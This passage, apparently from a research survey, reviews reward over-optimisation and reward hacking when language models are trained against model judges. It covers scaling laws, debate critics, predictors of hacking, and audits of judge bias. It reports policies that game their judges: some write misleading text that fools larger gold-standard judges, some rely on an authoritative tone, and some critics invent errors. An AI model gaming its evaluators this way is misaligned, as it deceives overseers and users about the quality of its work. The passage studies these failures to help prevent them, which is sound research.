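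Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about equally well. This is the form of their best-of-N law, so the results do not show which of the two formulas is better. With weak regularisation, most 6.9B runs peaked after only a quarter of a single pass through the data.

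The 1B model moved furthest from its starting point and over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation. In DPO the policy also serves as its own implicit reward model, so a larger model enlarges both, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of policy size and reward model size. Smaller models' implicit rewards also depended more on response length, which suggests that they relied on simpler features of the data.

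The choice of loss also affected over-optimisation. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, much as a preference model's loss does with hard labels. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed margin, so it penalises wider ones. At 6.9B, IPO showed little or no over-optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains two comparisons of the first and second, with opposite results. DPO's loss is at its minimum if the policy splits its probability evenly between these two, but also if it gives both no probability and always writes the third. Real datasets cover a tiny share of all possible responses, so there are many missing responses to which the policy could shift probability.

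### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026 by treating optimisation as a problem of selection. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n random responses is about σ√(2 log n) better than average when n is large. Two limits follow:

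- **The KL budget.** A policy that may diverge from its starting point by at most K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses. Its gain is therefore at most σ√(2K).
- **The comparisons.** A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses. It says nothing about any others, so the gain cannot exceed that of picking the best of these.

Combining the two gives

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

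where p is the fraction of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also proved that some choice of comparisons achieves a gain of the same order, even if the labels are noisy. Roughly, then, the gain grows as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation.

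If gains were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only 40%, and doubling that to 600,000 would add less than 3%.

A 70B preference model stood in for the true preference and labelled up to 300,000 pairs. Judges with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters learned from these labels and chose among as many as 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the 0.6B judge, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve that grows as the square root of M. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. The predicted form also fitted the results for the larger judges, and it still fitted well when a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

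The evidence for the law has gaps. In the main experiment, every prompt had 300 comparisons, so adding comparisons always meant adding prompts, and the variety of prompts may have mattered more than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. Instead, they tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

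The judge's size does not appear in the bound, but in practice a larger judge can still learn more from the same comparisons, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a judge cannot predict the reward of a response outside its data. A pretrained judge can predict such rewards to some extent, and a larger one usually predicts them more accurately.

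### Larger judges in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues' gold standard was a 32B model trained on votes for 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained their policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge labels them.

A 4B policy still benefited from judges larger than itself. Over each run's five best checkpoints, the policy averaged 1,467 Elo points with a 4B direct judge, 1,513 with an 8B one and 1,630 with a 14B one. On the usual Elo scale, the policy trained with the 14B judge would win about 72% of comparisons against the one trained with the 4B judge. Reasoning judges improved less steadily with size, and the 8B one produced a slightly better policy than the 14B one (1,488 against 1,437).

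In a simple formula fitted to 16 runs, the final policy's rating rises by 136 points for each doubling of a direct judge's size and by 176 for each doubling of the policy's own size. For reasoning judges, the figures are 116 and 119. The figures for policy size include the advantage a larger model has before training, so they do not show that it learned more from its judge.

Training the judge had mixed effects. With a 4B direct judge, training on the gold standard's labels raised the policy's peak from 476 points to 961. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they are not on the same scale as those above.) With a trained 4B reasoning judge, the policy peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, compared with 542 at the same step for the policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge. A more accurate judge did not always produce a better policy. A reasoning judge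 saved after 250 steps of its own training (79.2% accurate) produced a better policy than the same judge after 300 steps (82.3% accurate).

A policy could also be rated highly despite a serious fault. When the policy and the direct judge both had 4B parameters, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak rating began with the same line. The gold standard compares two stories at a time, so it cannot penalise a policy for opening every story the same way.

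### Reasoning judges and a deceived gold standard

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much larger test of reasoning judges on general requests. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 14B parameters learned from about 164,000 of its scores.

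The direct judges learned only to predict the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning, a form of distillation, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. This second stage mostly taught them to finish their judgments in the correct format. Because reasoning judges take more compute to run, the largest of them had 8B parameters.

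Three policies of 4B to 8B parameters were then trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Every direct judge led to severe reward hacking. The policies eventually earned nearly the maximum score from the judge they were trained on, while their scores from the gold standard rose at first and then collapsed. A larger direct judge generally delayed the collapse and raised the peak, as Gao and colleagues' laws predict, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the collapse.

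With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, by contrast, the gold standard's scores kept rising until the end of training. The judges' accuracy doesn't explain this difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold standard's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
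| 14B direct | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B direct, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

The 4B judge with distillation agreed with the gold standard slightly less often than the 14B direct judge, but only the policies trained with the 4B judge kept scoring well. An 8B reasoning judge trained without distillation was as accurate as the 4B judge, but its policies failed. So judges with the same accuracy on a fixed set of responses were not equally robust, contrary to what Gao and colleagues had suspected.

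The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8B judge on shorter reasoning from the gold standard. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens per verdict led to more severe reward hacking than one that wrote about 200, and neither did as well as the usual judge, which wrote about 980. Size still had some effect. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge got worse over time, though less so than those trained with a direct judge of the same size. An untrained 4B reasoning judge produced very little improvement.

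When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the 8B Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to get high ratings from the judge by writing misleading text instead of doing what users asked. It did this in all 100 cases they inspected. The misleading text also led the gold standard to rate these responses highly, although its instructions already warned about responses written to manipulate the score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to target this strategy, but it still worked.

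The gold standard's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then increased sharply, which suggests that the policies found an effective strategy at that point. Some of the slow early gains may have been genuine, but the late gains were not, at least for the Llama policy.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored lower, 39.1%, on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs, also learned to deceive. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. The other two policies trained with the 4B judge scored much lower on Arena-Hard.

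In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a judge, but warned that their laws might break down once models could. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an 8B policy deceived a gold standard about 15 times its size without training on the gold standard's scores.

The most likely explanation, though the experiment doesn't prove it, is that distillation passed on the gold standard's weaknesses along with its skill. A direct judge makes many errors of its own, which the gold standard detects when a policy exploits them. A judge that has learned to reason like the gold standard makes fewer such errors. That leaves the policy to exploit errors that both judges share, which the gold standard cannot detect. If so, the rising curve shows how closely the small judge resembles the large one and is not evidence that the policy has improved.

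This would also help to explain why Raychev and colleagues found the opposite, that direct judges usually trained better policies. Their gold standard was a direct judge, and they trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. In both studies, the judges that worked most like the gold standard were the most successful. Raychev and colleagues also trained their policies for only about 460 steps, fewer than Liu and colleagues' policies needed before their scores rose sharply.

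An answer key is much harder to game than a model judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes policies whose pass rate with a judge on maths problems rose while their accuracy stayed flat.

### The effect of a KL penalty

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty, the usual defence against over-optimisation, acted like early stopping. True reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty could not raise the peak. At a given distance, the penalty raised the judge's score but not the true reward, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality.

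Liu and colleagues found no benefit either. They trained the Llama policy with the 14B direct judge at four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and reward hacking occurred at all four. Raychev and colleagues varied β in online DPO, where it plays a similar role to the penalty weight. The policy peaked at about 378 Elo points with β = 0.1 and at 1,122 with β = 0.002. With β = 0.1, the best rating came at the last recorded step, so strong regularisation may mainly have slowed the policy down, and its results might have looked better in a longer run.

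*ARMOR* (2026) offers a reason why the penalty is weak. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses use some shortcut that the judge overrates. A policy that always uses the shortcut, but otherwise writes such responses as before, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the starting policy. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.46 points of reward, and the judge may easily overrate the shortcut by more than that. Raising β to 1 would make the penalty ten times as large, but for every useful change as well as for the shortcut. *ARMOR*'s experiments measured the penalty from the best policy found so far instead of the original one, and training with β = 0.1 still became unstable after a brief improvement.

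The penalty can still limit the damage. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last resort that restricts how far a flawed judge can shift the policy but does not correct the judge.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to keep the policy where the judge is accurate, which need not be close to the start. They argue that a policy exploiting an error often sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change to a response would make its score drop steeply. Their method penalises the size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions:

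maximise: average score − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In their experiments, this gave higher win rates than a KL penalty, with a GPT model as the judge of quality. Their theory covers only errors that produce sharp peaks. If a judge overrates a whole class of similar responses, the region is flat and the method may not help.

Another option is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies if a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh judge for each:

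true reward = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, a single run to d = 4 goes past the peak and ends with a reward of 0.61. Two stages that cover the same total distance give 1.31. This comparison assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a later analysis in which retraining on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

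## Reward-hacking experiments with checkable answers

In the over-optimisation experiments, another model stood in for true quality, and a policy could learn to get high scores from that model for poor answers too. Maths problems with known answers avoid this weakness. The judge sees the problem and the policy's solution, but not the reference answer, and decides whether the final answer is right. A program separately compares the policy's answer with the reference, and only the experimenter sees the result. If the judge accepts a growing share of wrong answers during training, the policy is hacking the reward.

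Researchers hide the answer key from the judge to imitate work that has no key, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research.

### Pass rates and accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a hidden answer key to check a self-rewarding loop on GSM8K. A 4B Qwen3 model answered in a fixed format that left little room for reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, using the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy barely changed.

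That gap depends on the policy as well as the judge:

pass rate − accuracy = (share of answers that are wrong × share of those accepted) − (share that are right × share of those rejected)

The share of wrong answers a judge accepts is a better measure for comparing policies of different sizes than the gap between pass rate and accuracy, because a stronger policy can shrink that gap and make a bad judge look fairly reliable. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 90% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the pass rate is 92%, which is 72 points too high. If the policy is right 84% of the time, the pass rate is 98%, only 14 points too high. When Zhou let the 4B model write out its reasoning on a variant of the test, the model started at 84% accuracy and the gap after self-play was only 9 points, yet the judge accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers.

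### The gap or the judge

Researchers disagree about what makes hacking worse. One account is that it depends on how much more capable the policy is than the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues write that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". A theory in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) is consistent with this account. It treats oversight as a game between two models and estimates the overseer's chance of success from the difference in their abilities. When the overseer was 400 Elo points weaker, its estimated chance was 52% in a debate game but 9% to 14% in three others.

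The other account is that hacking depends on the judge's own errors, whichever policy exploits them. If so, developers could use one good judge to train a series of larger policies, whereas if hacking depends mainly on the gap between judge and policy, they would have to improve the judge for every new policy.

Most experiments cannot distinguish between these accounts because replacing a 3B judge with a 7B one, for example, both improves the judge and changes its distance from the policy. Varying the policy while keeping the judge fixed is more informative. When Gao and colleagues did this, their 6B policy over-optimised no more than their 1.2B one.

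*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for three policy sizes, though on medical questions without an answer key. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three frontier reference models rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, whether the policy had 7B, 14B or 32B parameters. When gpt-oss-120b judged the 7B policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

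### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Haosen Wang tried to separate the two accounts by pairing different policies with different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters. Wang fine-tuned them on 2,000 GSM8K solutions, then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty. Each judge answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution's final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning, and the reward was calculated from the probabilities of those two words.

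Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept before training, so Wang measured the rest of the way to complete failure:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share at the start) / (1 − share at the start)

If a judge goes from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%, its fooled fraction is 31/84, or 0.37. The table shows the seven judges that trained the 0.5B policy, which answered 33% of held-out problems correctly at the start. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

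| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
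| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less, but size did not reliably predict how judges from different families compared. The three judges with 7B or 8B parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, and the 7B OLMo judge did slightly worse than the 3B Qwen one. The policies were also Qwen models, which may have given the Qwen judges an advantage.

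The wrong solutions that were accepted were mostly fluent, with an ordinary mistake. For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

None of the 12 policy-judge pairs produced a detectable gain in accuracy on held-out problems. The largest average gain at any checkpoint was 3.7 points, about one standard error on a test of 200 problems. Training with the weakest judges sharply reduced accuracy. Accuracy on training samples rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs. For the 1.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge, randomly sampled answers to held-out problems were 23 points more accurate after 50 steps, but answers produced by always choosing the most probable token improved by only 3.5 points, which could be noise. The policy was mainly giving its usual answer more often,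 as the theory of sharpening predicts.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too weak to improve these policies. To check this, Wang ran the same recipe with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, then tested the trained policies on 500 problems. The 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so it failed to improve under the judges because of their rewards. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Even a perfect judge might not have helped it within 150 steps, so although its results show how badly a judge can fail, they can't be used to estimate how much improvement the judge prevented.

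### Why the dispute remains open

Wang defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Two comparisons went against the idea that the gap between judge and policy determines how quickly the judge is fooled. In the first, the gap in the judge's favour was 2.4 for the 3B Qwen judge and 0.5B policy, and 1.5 for the 7B Qwen judge and 1.5B policy. If the idea were right, the 3B judge would have taken at least as long to fool as the 7B judge. Its fooled fraction instead reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7B judge, and levelled off at 0.82, compared with 0.41. The second comparison was between the 0.5B policy with the 1.5B judge and the 1.5B policy with the 3B judge.

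Across all 12 pairs, the final fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap. This favours the judge account, but the 95% interval for the difference between the correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the difference could be due to chance. More pairs of the same kind would help only a little, because the gap for any one policy is the logit of the judge's AUC minus a constant, and that policy's judges therefore rank in the same order under both accounts. Only comparisons between policies can distinguish the accounts, and Wang had only two policies, both small.

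The experiment also barely tests a judge clearly weaker than its policy, which is the main case the gap account addresses. The only judge smaller than the policy it trained was a 0.6B Qwen3 model, paired with the 1.5B policy. The judge solved 58.5% of the test problems and the policy solved 61%, so the judge was only slightly weaker. The policy fooled it almost completely, but did the same to the 1.5B Qwen judge.

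The two accounts also overlap, because a judge's quality depends on which policy's answers it scores. Each of the four judges that trained both policies had a lower AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers than on the 0.5B policy's. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in self-training. A bigger policy can therefore make a judge less accurate before any hacking begins. But the 1.5B policy didn't consistently fool its judges more. It fooled the 3B Qwen judge less (0.65, compared with 0.82) and the 7B one about as much (0.41, compared with 0.37).

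### Making the judge answer first

Reading a solution can persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer. Zhou found that a judge told to work out the answer itself still accepted 72% of wrong answers when it could see the policy's solution. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. With this second version as the reward, the share of wrong answers accepted stayed at zero throughout self-play.

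Zhou proved a limit on how often such judges accept wrong answers. If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This is a reason to use a larger judge, since larger models usually solve more problems.

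But Zhou tested the method in favourable conditions. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems, while the restricted answer format held the policy's accuracy to about 20%. If the policy were the better solver, the judge would reject correct answers whenever it failed to find them itself. The method also requires answers that can be matched, which rules out essays and most advice.

### Adding a trained critic

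Kenton and colleagues studied a policy with more potential than its judge. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge alone solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

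In plain RLAIF, the judge read each solution and voted eight times, and the share of votes in favour was the reward. Accuracy rose, then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy's solutions increasingly relied on an authoritative tone and commentary aimed at the judge. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The alternative was debate, in which two models argue before a judge. Here the same policy learned to play both roles. As the generator, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it wrote a short critique of it. The judge read both before voting. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. After training, a developer would keep only the generator role.

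| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise the benefit as a share of the difference between judge rewards and true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The percentage is uncertain because only one run used true answers. At 75.85%, the lower end of that run's 95% interval, the same 2.11 points would be 66% of the gap. The comparison also uses each method's peak accuracy, which the researchers could find only with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop plain RLAIF.

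Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs and only about half of each batch trained the generator. But slower training alone would not easily explain why accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then stayed there.

The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Plain RLAIF then led to hacking sooner, and one critique was not enough to keep the judge reliable. Letting the generator reply to the critique nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge and a single critique, although the reply had not helped with the normal judge. These results are consistent with both sides of the dispute, because weakening the judge both lowered its quality and widened the gap.

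The remedy also has to keep the critic from hacking the judge. Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic learned to quibble, and with the weakened judge it sometimes invented errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it got more reward for attacking them.

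Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) had less favourable results. Kenton and colleagues say it used a similar design with a Qwen3 model of about 30B parameters. They report that the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with unfounded objections and reward hacking got worse. They also point out that the Qwen3 model could already solve most of its easier problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning. Both teams saw critics exploit the judge, so they disagree mostly about whether developers can contain this. The generator can still improve while the critic misleads the judge, as long as correct solutions still win more votes than wrong ones.

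Debate may also require a sufficiently able judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with a single model arguing its case, on code, logic and maths. Debate helped only when the judge's ability was above a threshold. The team's paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), leaves open whether this result carries over to training.

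Two simpler changes failed in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Hacking developed faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions, the usual format in RLAIF, than when it judged them one at a time. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline worse. Training on only a fifth of the problems also sped up hacking. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a policy can learn to hack from relatively few examples because exploiting a weakness in the judge tends to work on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific.

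### Predicting hacking before training

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will eventually exploit any fixed judge, however intelligent. If they are right, a better judge only delays hacking, and developers need to know which of the judge's errors a policy will find first and how soon. Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict both in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026). Their judges had an easier task than those above because they only had to compare the policy's answer with a reference answer.

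The researchers started from 14 known kinds of worthless response that some judges mark as correct. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each kind and how often the judge accepted it. The product is the exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses of that kind × share of those accepted

Each step had 256 responses. If 1% of the policy's responses are of one kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is 2.3 rewarded responses per step. If 4% are of another kind and the judge accepts 40% of those, the exposure is 4.1. Lyu and colleagues would predict that the policy exploits the second kind first, even though the judge rejects a larger share of it.

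Their policy, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, almost never wrote such responses on its own, so they added a controlled number of them to its fine-tuning data. They then trained it against seven judges and counted how often each method picked the first error that the policy exploited.

| Experiment | Runs with exploitation | Correct using exposure | Correct using the judge's acceptance rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
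| Main runs | 12 of 36 | 12 | 6 |
| Reruns with one kind of response blocked | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 |
| New runs with only two kinds added | 6 of 6 | 6 | 2 |

How often the policy wrote each kind of response was an even worse predictor in the main runs, where it was correct for only 2 of the 12. In the reruns and new runs, all nine correctly predicted cases also began within the predicted range of training steps. Exposure did not predict later changes, in which a second kind of response sometimes replaced the first.

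This suggests that neither side of the gap dispute is fully right, since the first error to be exploited depends on the policy's tendencies as well as the judge's weaknesses. A judge's accuracy was again a poor guide to how well it would resist exploitation. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against a judge that was 97.9% accurate and against the 93.3% accurate model it came from. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. Similarly, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model judges were more accurate than rule-based programs on fixed sets of maths answers but easier to hack in training.

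All the exploitation occurred on problems that the policy usually got wrong, because GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others. If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. A worthless response that the judge accepts therefore gets a much larger update when the policy produces few good answers. A larger policy that solves more of the training problems might be less exposed to this kind of hacking, though Lyu and colleagues trained only one size. Their method also covers only errors that someone has already listed, and a capable policy may find others.

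Wang had less success with a more elaborate predictor. From eight candidate measures, he chose one that tracked the fooled fraction very closely in the first eight pairs. He then set his prediction before testing it on three new judges. The measure got two of the three comparisons between them right, while plain AUC got all three right. Three judges are too few to choose between the measures, since random guessing would rank all three judges correctly one time in six.

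Researchers can also forecast hacking across policy sizes, at least when the reward comes from tests of a program rather than from a judge. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with known loopholes. For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probability that the policy writes a correct solution, exploits a loophole or does something else. It learns from real runs how the rewarded responses in one step change these probabilities in the next, including on other problems.

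Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6B policy, then used it to predict when a 4B policy would exploit loopholes in at least half of its responses. Across eight new training recipes, the typical error was 11.3%. The simulator used less compute and was more accurate than using five real runs of each recipe to predict the others, which gave an error of 23.5%. The 4B policy's starting rate of hacking was not enough to predict when it would reach that level, because the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem also affected the timing. Using the simulator to choose a better order nearly doubled the length of training before hacking took over. The method depends on a program that can recognise the hacks in the earlier runs, and such a program is much harder to write when the reward comes from a judge's opinion of an essay.

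## Audits of bias and shared error in model judges

A judge's random mistakes mostly slow training, but a policy can learn to exploit consistent ones. To find consistent mistakes, researchers change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the two responses, and check whether the verdict changes. These audits rarely involve training a policy, so they can show that an error exists but not whether a policy would learn to exploit it.

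### Position bias

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early test of model judges, found strong position bias in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1. Most judges favoured whichever response came first. Lee and colleagues found the bias much stronger in their smallest labeller, and the preferred position also changed with model size. When PaLM 2 Large chose the same position after the responses were swapped, it chose the first position 94% of the time. In the same situation, PaLM 2 Small chose the second position 91% of the time, and Extra-Small did so 99% of the time.

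Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders works whichever position the bias favours, but it weakens the label. Suppose an unbiased judge would give the better response a probability of 73%, or log-odds of 1, and position bias adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The judge then gives the better response 95% when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which still favours the better response, but by less than 73% would. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover 73%, provided the bias is constant.

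Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested much larger models on multiple-choice questions. They put the correct answer at (A) for every question, then at (B), then (C), then (D), and measured the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions.

| Model | Difference, direct answers | Difference, written reasoning first |
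|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

They conclude that size greatly reduces position bias. The Qwen3 results support this when the models write out their reasoning. When the models answered directly, as many labellers do, the bias did not keep falling after 8B parameters. The bias was also often worse outside English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points even with reasoning.

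Tests that compare whole responses show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges and measured how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from 50%. Small and cheap models were generally the most biased, with Qwen3 8B off by 19 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4. But GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, by only 1. Running a judge repeatedly does not reveal this bias, since Qwen3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time.

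This measure also fails to detect a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on just as many others. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) directly counted how often swapping the two summaries reversed a judge's verdict. When the judges had to pick a winner, this happened on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1.

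Bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found about the same modest bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more biased. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. Such pairs are common in RLAIF because both responses usually come from the same policy, so even a developer with a very large labeller has good reason to label each pair in both orders.

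### Length and polish

Swapping the order of the responses does not correct a judge's preference for long answers, and any policy can learn to write more. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) warned that RLAIF could produce needlessly long responses for this reason. Even a small bias can have a large effect. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, overrating an extra paragraph by 0.1 points multiplies the odds of the longer version by 2.7 in the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective.

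Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 2026. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, with no obvious relation to the judge's size. These correlations are surprisingly low, given that better answers are often somewhat longer, and they come from a single judging prompt. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), however, found a length bias in three of the four judges it studied.

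The best evidence on size comes from the WorldPM experiments, where larger preference models relied less on length and were better at rejecting well-written answers with planted errors. Length bias also occurs with human labels. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on human labels lengthened the policies' summaries nearly as much as training on AI labels did.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

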